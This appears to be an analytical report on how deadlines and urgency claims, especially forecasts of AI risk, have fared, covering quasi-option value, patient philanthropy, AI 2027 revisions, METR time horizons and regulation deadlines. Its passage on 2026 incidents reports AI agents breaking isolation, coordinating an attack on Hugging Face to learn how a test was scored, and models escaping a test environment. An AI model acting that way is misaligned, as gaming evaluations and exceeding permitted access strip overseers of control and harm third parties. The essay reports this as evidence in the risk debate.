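Waiting is valuable when it keeps a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can be a reason to restrict an activity that causes it. Economists call the value of being able to learn before taking an irreversible step "quasi-option value".

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that people can preserve or clear for farming. Suppose farming is worth 60 now and 140 later. The forest is worth 20 now. Later it will turn out, with equal probability, to be worth either 20 or 300, perhaps because of a useful plant.

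| Choice | Value now | Average value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Preserve it forever | 20 | 160 | 180 |
| Preserve it now and decide later | 20 | 220 | 240 |

Someone who compared only the first two choices would clear the forest. But the third choice, waiting, is better because the owner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and farm the land if it doesn't. The quasi-option value is 40, the difference between 240 and the value of the best choice without waiting. This gain comes entirely from learning more about the forest before deciding.

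We have few measurements of this value in practice. According to the OECD, a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that the value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

Caution favors waiting in the forest example only because waiting is the step that people can undo. With global warming, as the OECD points out, both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Governments can't recover money spent on the wrong power plants, or restore a glacier that melts while they gather information. A fair comparison has to count both losses, though skeptics mostly emphasize the money and advocates the glacier.

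The harm also depends on whether the measure or delay can be reversed. A government can repeal a temporary tax within a year, though it can't return what people have already lost by it. It can't undo a forced sterilization at all. A city that puts off a flood wall may lose nothing in a dry year, while a country that delays protecting a species until it dies out has lost it for good. So a reversible measure deserves a lower standard of proof than an irreversible one, and so does a reversible delay.

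### Saving for a better moment

Some donors wait much longer to give, an approach the economist Philip Trammell defends in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* (2020). At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $130,000 in a century and about $17 million in two. A donor who cares as much about people in 2220 as about people today should therefore think hard before spending the money now.

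*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) adds that a patient donor has to consider how other funders, most of whom are less patient, will respond. If the donor pays for a project now, the others may spend less on it, so the gift achieves less than it appears to. The donor's money may achieve much more in a later year, when the impatient funders have spent theirs.

Patient donors save partly so that they can spend heavily at urgent moments, but they set a high bar for what counts as one. Pablo (2020), in *Phil Trammell*, reports that Trammell thought the coronavirus pandemic, then just beginning, was unlikely to qualify.

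The weak point is that the fund may not survive. If there is a 2% chance each year that a war, a lawsuit or bad trustees will destroy it, it has only about a 13% chance of lasting a century, and the average value of the $1,000 falls from about $130,000 to about $17,000. That is still a good return, but only if a dollar does nearly as much good then as now. Someone who thinks a catastrophe may end civilization before then should lower the figure further.

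*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025) makes another argument against waiting to give. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people now and they invest it at 7% a year, their portfolios will be worth $8.68 trillion in 2126. So poor people could do the waiting themselves, and if they would rather spend the money, they presumably need it more now. This is a good argument for giving a family cash now rather than later. It is weaker for a donor trying to help people who aren't born yet, since today's recipients may not save for them.

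Even very patient donors would probably spend something now. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* quotes Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, who thinks such donors might give away half a percent of their portfolio instead of 4%.

In a 2014 essay on how to reduce risks to human survival, Ord asked which kinds of work are more valuable when done early. His main reason for waiting is that the farther away a danger is, the harder it is to know what will help. A researcher may spend ten years on the wrong problem, or on one that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

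He thought other work should come early:

- changing direction, because a field that is heading the wrong way loses more the longer it continues
- training and better organization, because people then have longer to use the improvement
- growth, because an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later
- research that has to happen in stages, because ten teams can't do the tenth stage before someone has finished the ninth

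Ord was least sure about research done in stages, because he didn't know how many years ahead it needed to start. He also made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is credible, because everything else depends on it.

He advised concentrating on direction, skills and growth for the next ten years and leaving most direct research for later. This advice relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040. The ten years ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule, more of the effort should now go into direct work. A claim that it is time to act can therefore be wrong in one decade and right in the next, even if nobody's reasoning has changed.

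Ord's career shows what can be lost by heeding a deadline that is too early. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity, because he feared that advanced AI might arrive first. There was time, and he now considers the book one of the best things he has done. He later thought it was too late to write another. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Even if a late book would be useless, the project keeps about 80% of its value, and giving it up over a deadline that is probably wrong would waste most of that. People who skip a degree or decide not to start an organization because time is short run the same risk.

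### Between acting and waiting

Most real choices include a step that costs less than full action. An organization that uses old encryption, for example, can list the places it appears long before replacing it all. In the example where C is 10, L is 100, p is 0.2 and q is 0.3, acting now costs 10 and waiting costs 7.4 on average. Suppose a small step costing 1 would reduce the chance of the window shutting from 30% to 10%. The average total cost would then be 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 9) = 4.8, which is less than either.

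Some small steps preserve the chance to act later, and others help people learn whether the problem is real. A step that does neither only makes people look concerned. People may also feel they have done their part and stop there, so a small step is better when it comes with an agreement about what should happen next.

Governments protected the ozone layer more or less in steps, doing more as the evidence improved. In 1978, when the science was still uncertain, the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons in most spray cans, where they were easy to replace. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, but it also required regular scientific reviews. In 1990, with much stronger evidence, governments agreed to phase them out completely.

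Wiblin (2026) reports that Ord recommends a similar mixture for AI, with governments preparing for the possibility that it arrives early while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

In a trigger-based commitment, people agree in advance what evidence would make them act and what they would then do. A city might agree to start building a flood wall when the sea has risen by a stated amount. Skeptics can agree to this without accepting the danger today, and advocates don't have to win the argument again when the evidence arrives. The agreement can also include what evidence would end it. For example, it might lapse if the sea hasn't risen by a certain date. That answers the complaint that people who warn repeatedly will never admit they were wrong.

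The trigger has to leave enough time to act. If the wall takes ten years to build and the city will need it five years after the sea reaches the agreed level, waiting for that level means the wall will be finished five years late. A trigger also doesn't suit a danger that gives no measurable sign before the harm. People can also move the trigger when it becomes inconvenient, so someone other than those who will have to pay should read the measurements.

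A lower trigger level produces more false alarms. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) warns that frequent false alarms make a hazard less likely to prompt early action over time, but that openness from the agencies can help maintain trust. American tornado forecasters raised their level to reduce false alarms, and they now miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning time had about equal effects on casualties, so forecasters could not save lives simply by trading one for the other. If action costs 10 and the loss is 100, a trigger level that never produces a false alarm is almost certainly too high.

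## What deadlines have been set for AI risk, and how have they fared?

People who worry about AI have given dates for when it will gain certain abilities, when it will cause serious harm, and when governments will lose the chance to prevent that harm. Some forecasts of AI's abilities were far too early and others far too late. Hardly anyone has given a date for an AI catastrophe, so there are few such forecasts to check. The best-known deadline for governments passed in April 2026, and by then some of the proposed measures had become law.

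### Forecasts of AI's abilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has probably done more than anyone else to spread the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, at first predicted dates that were much too early. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) collects several of them. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

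In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that could rewrite its own code. He thought that once such an AI had nanotechnology, the world economy could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Modern AI has instead needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, which Hanson had thought more important than Yudkowsky did.

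Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked. He later explained that he had used the first ones that came to mind and might well have found better forecasts with more thought. We therefore can't use his list to estimate how often Yudkowsky is right. But the nanotechnology forecast and the guess of 2008 or 2010 both failed outright. They resemble Yudkowsky's later warnings because in each he confidently claimed that a new technology would soon transform or end the world.

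One critic replied to Garfinkel that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry", because most people with cleaner records never made a big claim. That is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments. But Garfinkel was asking whether to adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI will kill everyone, and Yudkowsky's past overconfidence matters a lot to that question.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, had long believed that general AI was decades away. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, he left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. By then he had shortened his estimate and expected AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Within two years, critics accused him of crying wolf, when even the early end of his range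 was still ahead. However, nobody could show before 2043 that the forecast was too early, and a government can't tell from so wide a range whether to act this year or in ten years.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assessed eight of the essay's main predictions in mid-2026. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade.

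### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. One co-author is Scott Alexander, the blogger who criticized the coffee argument. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at a fictional company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to score the scenario as a forecast and not only as a warning.

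*AI 2027* uses a date somewhat earlier than its authors' median forecasts, but they didn't choose it just for effect. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the scenario's timeline was similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%.

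The scenario, published in April 2025, has the leap from automated coding to superintelligence begin about 21 months later and end about 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the leap would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the true dates would be somewhat later than this simple calculation gives, because they expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow.

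Some of the scenario's predictions were too high and others too low. It predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion a year, and the company reached about $20 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which other forecasters made similar mistakes. They expected a score of 88% on the same test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%, and they predicted about half of what AI companies earned.

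The grade depends partly on which version of the forecast one uses. The forecasters originally published a graph with an error in it. AI's progress on longer coding tasks was 66% as fast as the erroneous curve but 104% as fast as a central estimate from their model. They disclosed this and published all their gradings, so a skeptic can recalculate the grade.

Their forecasts have since moved several times. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier still. The largest change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The last two rows of the table concern a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

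| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, medians somewhat later |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding is 2029, Lifland's is the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

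These dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, each time for published reasons. A skeptic might compare them to the climate deadlines that were repeatedly pushed back, but someone who merely wanted to keep people alarmed would have had little reason to announce in 2025 that there was more time.

The November change rests heavily on one report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's central estimate was that research progress at Anthropic, an AI company, had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was a speed-up of 1.7 times, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Critics had called the group alarmist, but it was too cautious on at least this measure. In August,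 its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative before publication, saying this material could help other AI developers. METR also warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Other people moved their forecasts because of the same report. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put AI less than a year from fully improving itself. Forecasts that changed together in November 2026 should therefore count as closer to one new piece of evidence than to several.

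### How long a task can AI do?

METR also measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its time horizon is two hours. The longest time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's mostly software tasks, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year, so 27 hours would become nearly seven working weeks by late 2027.

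That is very fast, but slower than one version of *AI 2027*. In a model trajectory matching the scenario's speed, by the end of 2026 AI succeeds 80% of the time at coding tasks of about three working weeks. The public models' 27 hours is less than one working week, at a success rate of only 50%. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks and the scenario describes a company's best internal model. AI can also speed up research more than the scenario predicted even if the tasks it completes are shorter.

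The models also did poorly on some of the new tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but the choice of a research direction is harder to check.

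*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares charts like METR's with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. By Naam's reconstruction, the charts implied that the best AI on 1 September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes.

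Naam is right that success on tidy tests is a poor guide to messy work. But an 80% success rate is a demanding standard for real requests, because some are impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out. If a quarter are, even a perfect worker can't reach 80%. The twelve-minute figure therefore probably understates what AI can do with a well-defined job. Neither measure gives the task length at which AI becomes dangerous.

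### What the skeptics expected

Skeptics have also made forecasts that fared badly. In January 2023, ChatGPT got a D on an economics exam set by Bryan Caplan, a professor at George Mason University. Caplan then bet that no AI would get an A on at least five of six such exams by 2029. Within three months, a newer model, GPT-4, got an A on the same exam. Caplan had chosen the subject of the bet himself, as Ehrlich had.

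In the summer of 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed what AI could not do in an essay quoted in his *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human intervention. He also saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists and technologists except in menial work, such as autocomplete for coding. Little more than a year later, public models were finishing software tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that in 2026 one of the company's models found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

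Marcus also found it unbelievable that all the weaknesses on his list would disappear in 24 to 36 months. That period runs until at least the summer of 2027, and he could still be right, given the weak results on judgment. But he underestimated what AI could do before they were all fixed, such as finding a security flaw in a browser while still sometimes losing at chess to a 1970s games console.

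These misses don't make the early forecasts correct. But a reader who looks only at Yudkowsky's failed dates will expect AI advances to keep coming later than predicted, even though they have often come earlier since 2023.

### Predictions of harm

In December 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. Soon afterward, a contributor to the EA Forum checked whether advocates had made specific predictions of catastrophe that turned out false. The contributor looked at several articles and posts that made the accusation, found that none cited such a prediction, and then asked people on Twitter for examples.

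None of the replies met the contributor's standard. Most complaints were about rules that advocates had proposed, or about general alarm. One concerned the protest group StopAI, which had supposedly claimed that every model above a low size threshold risked sudden human extinction and later deleted the claim. The contributor couldn't confirm this but found it believable.

This was a weak search. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the contributor admitted that many of them already sympathized with AI safety. The search also left out Yudkowsky's public forecast that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default, which Garfinkel had written about on the same forum. That forecast concerned a different technology, but it was a dated prediction of doom from the best-known person in the field. The search is some evidence that failed predictions of AI doom by a set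 date are rare, but it is not evidence that advocates are good at predicting harm.

A rule that counts only dated predictions also favors people who avoid dates. Yudkowsky now refuses to give any, which the contributor thought was either to his credit or a "ginormous cop-out". The contributor did set a deadline, writing that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf. The ten years end around the beginning of 2035.

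### Precautions that critics count as predictions

Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version for nine months because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI may have been too cautious, but its fear was not about human extinction, and it had not predicted a disaster by any date.

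The open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies didn't stop, and more powerful systems have not destroyed civilization, but the letter didn't predict that they would have by now. Its signers could consistently have thought that the chance was small and that reducing it was worth a six-month pause.

Rules based on computing power are a harder case. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, classed models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as able to threaten humanity's existence if they had the wrong goals. It recommended outside audits, strict security and the withdrawal of models that developers couldn't prove trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, and people were using it without catastrophe. The EA Forum contributor, who was defending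 the safety advocates, thought the limit was a mistake.

Taking a precaution implies something about the odds of harm, even though it isn't a prediction. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A test that prevents it and costs $1 million per model is worthwhile if each model has more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe. A thousand harmless models would hardly count against that test. A ban that costs $100 billion per model is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%, and a thousand harmless models would all but rule that out. So critics can fairly cite the lack of catastrophes so far against very expensive rules for small models, but it is a poor argument against cheap tests.

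### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* recalls a warning that has held up better. In 2023 the company said that advanced models might pose real risks within two or three years, which meant by late 2026, both in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The word "might" made the warning hard to prove wrong. The flaws the company's model found in 2026 show that the hacking risk emerged within that period, though defenders can use the same ability to repair software. There is less evidence about weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved models to stricter precautions over biological risks in 2025, which shows concern about what the models could do but isn't evidence of an attack.

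In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through a message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg writes that the letter followed reports of two OpenAI models escaping from a closed test environment.

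This incident is good evidence for part of the safety argument. Researchers had warned for years that capable AI might break rules to get a better score, and this time it did so against a real company. In the terms of the drug-dose argument, this dose did some harm. But a break-in at one company is very far from an AI that governments can't stop, and investigators could still work out what the agents had done. The incident is even weaker evidence about dates, since someone who expected superintelligence in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2045 could both have predicted an attack like this.

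In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI's goals in line with human ones, estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Humanity's survival to 2036 would be only weak evidence against an estimate near 10%, so the forecast is best judged by his reasons. One is his view that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling a superintelligent system.

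### Eighteen months to regulate

On 31 October 2024, Anthropic wrote that governments "should urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months" and that the window for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast". To support this, it cited a software engineering test on which the best score had risen from 1.96% to 49% in a year. It also warned that lawmakers who waited might pass hasty rules that slowed progress without preventing harm.

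The company wanted developers to publish their safety policies and risk test results, with some way to check their accuracy. It also wanted incentives for effective precautions, and simple, narrow rules. It preferred a national American law but suggested state laws as a backstop in case Congress was too slow.

The eighteen months ended in April 2026. By then:

- California had passed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026.
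- New York had passed a similar law in December 2025, to take effect in 2027.
- The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models had begun to apply in August 2025, though the EU had adopted them before Anthropic's statement.
- Congress had passed no comparable law, and President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

Anthropic therefore got much of the transparency it asked for, at least from the states, but little independent checking and no national law. Electe's *Anthropic Urges Proactive AI Regulation as Technology Advances*, a company newsletter, added a note in June 2026 saying that the window "has now closed" because no unified federal framework had appeared. That treats a missed deadline as a lost opportunity, but Congress can still pass the law, and it would still do some good.

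Anthropic evidently agrees. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published that June, argues that transparency alone is not enough, and the company now wants governments to have legal power to block dangerous releases. This fits two accounts of the original eighteen-month deadline. The company may have chosen a rough date to get lawmakers moving, or the danger may have grown as it expected, so that mild rules that would have been adequate in 2025 no longer are. The flaws its model found are some evidence for the second account. If that account is right, the chance to manage with mild rules has passed, but stronger rules could still work.

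The fear of hasty laws has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Politicians are now reacting to incidents and public anger, so whatever they pass next will be less "proactive" than what Anthropic wanted. If those laws turn out clumsy, the company will have been right to warn against waiting. Its own interests also deserve some suspicion. Anthropic had followed a published safety policy since 2023, so a law requiring one would have burdened it less than a rival without one. But it would also be subject to the stricter powers it now asks for.

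### Red lines by the end of 2026

The international deadline is tighter. The *red lines* call sets a deadline of the end of 2026, fifteen months after its launch, for an agreement with limits that are already "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The Montreal Protocol came more than two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, and it covered a few chemicals with known substitutes. AI companies and governments have far more to lose from strict limits, and inspectors would find a forbidden training run harder to recognize than a factory making refrigerant.

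In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues were still calling for an international agreement, so the deadline looks almost certain to be missed. That will show that fifteen months was too little time to negotiate, but not whether the opportunity has gone. An agreement in 2028 could work about as well if countries can still detect and stop dangerous projects then. An agreement would work much less well if a dangerous model can by then run on equipment that nobody tracks, and in that case the people who wanted one in 2026 would have been right to hurry.

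### The race with China

People who want AI to advance faster make now-or-never claims too. The most common one is that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead and keep it. Anthropic, which also campaigns for regulation, has published two scenarios for which country will lead in AI in 2028.

This is a closing window only if a short lead turns into a lasting one. That could happen if the leading country's AI greatly sped up its own improvement and the other country couldn't copy it. Lifland and colleagues forecast the first condition and are alarmed by it, so a politician who calls their dates hype can't consistently tell voters that the race will be decided in the next two years.

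The second condition looks doubtful. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training methods for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. *AI 2027* put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the top American companies were no more than two months apart. *Situational Awareness* was most clearly wrong in expecting models that anyone can download to fade away. If strong models are available to everyone, a country can lose the lead without losing access to the technology. Marcus similarly argues that both countries will have their own language models whatever happens.

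Earlier races give mixed evidence. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" and expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that it had 10 to 25. But the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. The United States had been the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but this didn't give it a permanent lead.

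A lead of a few months could still matter a great deal in a war or in defending networks against hackers. But that is a much stronger argument for protecting particular systems and keeping models secure than for skipping safety tests, since a stolen model would help China just as much whether or not Americans had tested it.

### Do early dates backfire?

Marcus thinks the people who warned that AGI was near helped to bring about the race they feared. He argues that by telling everyone language models would soon change the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He also fears that people won't listen when real AGI arrives. But he writes that even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot" of time to prepare.

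The first part is plausible, and supporters of AI safety have said similar things about their own movement. But Marcus doesn't measure the effect. The companies were also promising AGI, and investors could try the products themselves. He also quotes the writer Casey Mock's claim that the doomers' forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". That is hard to reconcile with events moving at 65 to 75% of the pace one scenario predicted.

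A supporter of AI safety raised an early version of the cry-wolf concern on the EA Forum in 2023, when scientists and company heads had just begun to warn the public. The supporter thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. If so, people in 2028 would look back on the alarm of 2023 as silly, just as the real danger was approaching. The supporter advised telling the public that nobody knows the date and that it may well be decades off, but that some choices can't wait.

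Other members replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by then that few people would feel misled. So far, their prediction looks closer to the truth. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post seen by more than 100 million people. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million views.

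Lichtenberg warns against reading too much into this. Coxon's argument was not obviously new, and the public had already turned against data centers over issues such as electricity bills. Repetition also makes people more likely to believe a claim, whether or not it is true. So the failed or premature warnings haven't yet made people stop listening, but the size of the audience isn't evidence that the danger has grown.

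In 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, proposed that if the situation still felt basically the same in 2028, the community should pause and ask whether its focus on doom was a mistake. The contributor had seen two decades of attempts to frighten people into action lead to burnout and dubious results, and suspected that the community's dread had psychological as well as logical causes.

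More advocates should set a date in advance, but the choice of 2028 drew fair objections. One reader guessed that most people who expected AGI fairly soon expected it around 2032 to 2037, so 2028 passing without AGI would refute only the earliest forecasts. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, with a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, or a slow one, with a 10% chance. If 2028 passes without AGI, the chance of the fast path drops from 50% to about 36%. That should change some plans but shouldn't end the worry. The contributor also never managed to define "basically like it does today", and 2025 already looks distant now that time horizons have jumped from one hour to 27.

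The usual reply to these critics is that planning for an early date is different from predicting it. A hospital can rehearse for a pandemic every winter without predicting one each time. If there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives within three years, someone has to prepare for that case now, because nobody can do it afterward. In the other 80% of cases, others will have time to help.

This is a sound defense of people who prepare, as long as they state the odds. It doesn't cover a forecast like *AI 2027*, whose authors said they were trying to be accurate, or the claim in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If 2027 ends without one, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, the forecasters will have been wrong and should say so.

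Planning for early dates can also go too far when every donor does it. If each separately decides that the next few years matter most, nobody funds work that takes twenty years, such as building an international inspection agency. The donors may be right that AI could arrive soon and still leave the world unprepared if it doesn't.

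## How can a credible urgency claim be told from a habitual one?

The best-known attempt to identify good warnings is *Warnings*, a 2017 book by Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy. They call people whose sound warnings were ignored "Cassandras," after the princess in Greek myth who foresaw the fall of Troy but convinced no one. The book has seven case studies of warnings that proved accurate (Shelf Awareness, *Warnings*, 2017).

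Clarke and Eddy built a "Cassandra coefficient" from these cases, which Clarke explains in a video for Big Think. It covers the person giving the warning, the people who would have to act, the danger itself and the critics. The person giving the warning matters most. Cassandras are recognized experts who work from data, feel personally responsible and typically haven't predicted a disaster before. The decision makers have other plans, the danger is often huge or unprecedented, and the critics reject the warning without showing that the data are wrong. According to MIT News, Clarke also says that Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to find the mistake.

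Much of this explains why people ignore a warning, not whether it is true. Officials also ignore false warnings about huge, unprecedented dangers. The warning in every case study proved accurate, so nobody can tell from them how many false warnings fit the same description. A reader of *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke's summary of the book in The Pennsylvania Gazette, pointed out that he could start a blog for every major city and predict an economic collapse in each, and he would be right about a few but deserve no credit.

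Bayesian Investor (2018), a professional investor's blog, describes this problem in practice. The book praises someone who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but thousands of equally competent people warn about one company or another, and the investor ignores most of them. The investor also applied the coefficient to Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of the book's cases, and found that it would have given the true warning fairly low priority.

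The criteria even count against people the book takes seriously. Its chapter on AI features Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had already predicted doom from nanotechnology. Clarke also treats the climate scientist James Hansen as a possible Cassandra on sea level, though Hansen had given a famous climate warning in 1988. That warning was largely right, so it should count in his favor. Clarke is impressed that Hansen's critics accuse him only of "leaps of faith" and don't dispute his data. But von Foerster's population data were good too, and his doomsday prediction was wrong because of the leap he made from them.

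Expertise and open data are still worth looking for. In Mazur's study, warnings from conventional scientific research were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners.

### Eight tests

The fourth test includes Clarke and Eddy's demand for data that others can check, and the fifth comes from research on forecasting. The other tests, and the choice of these eight, are based on what went right and wrong with earlier deadlines. Nobody has tried the whole list on warnings whose outcomes were still unknown.

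The first test is whether the advocate names what will end the chance to act. A named cause, such as a shrinking carbon budget, gives other people something to measure. But a clear and plausible cause can still be wrong, as Ehrlich's was.

The date should also follow from that cause, so that different measurements would give a different date. Round numbers and summit dates are usually chosen for other reasons. However, some real dangers have no date that anyone can calculate. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, explains that ecosystems, financial markets and the climate can shift suddenly at thresholds that are extremely hard to predict. Slower recovery from small shocks may be a sign that a threshold is near, but such signs don't give a year, so listeners who insist on one will favor advocates who make it up.

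One test is whether acting after the deadline would achieve much less than acting before it. If acting a year late would achieve nearly as much, the problem may be important, but the deadline isn't real. The answer can differ for different people, though. Bans on leaded gasoline protected later generations but came too late for the children who had already grown up breathing its fumes.

An advocate should give odds and explain what would count against the claim. "A 20% chance by 2030" can be compared with other people's estimates and revised, while "soon" is too vague to be proved wrong. But odds can seem more precise than the evidence allows. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no foundation, because there is no set of similar past events, as there is for car accidents, and no exact model, as there is for poker. Estimates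 differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such numbers are personal judgments, but calling a risk "urgent" is an even vaguer personal judgment.

Scoring an advocate's past forecasts shows whether their confidence deserves any weight. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did no better than simple rules such as assuming that trends would continue, and that famous experts did worse than obscure ones. Researchers often score forecasts by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If one of five predicted disasters happens, a forecaster who gave each a 90% chance has an average score of 0.65, while one who gave each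 a 20% chance scores 0.16. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

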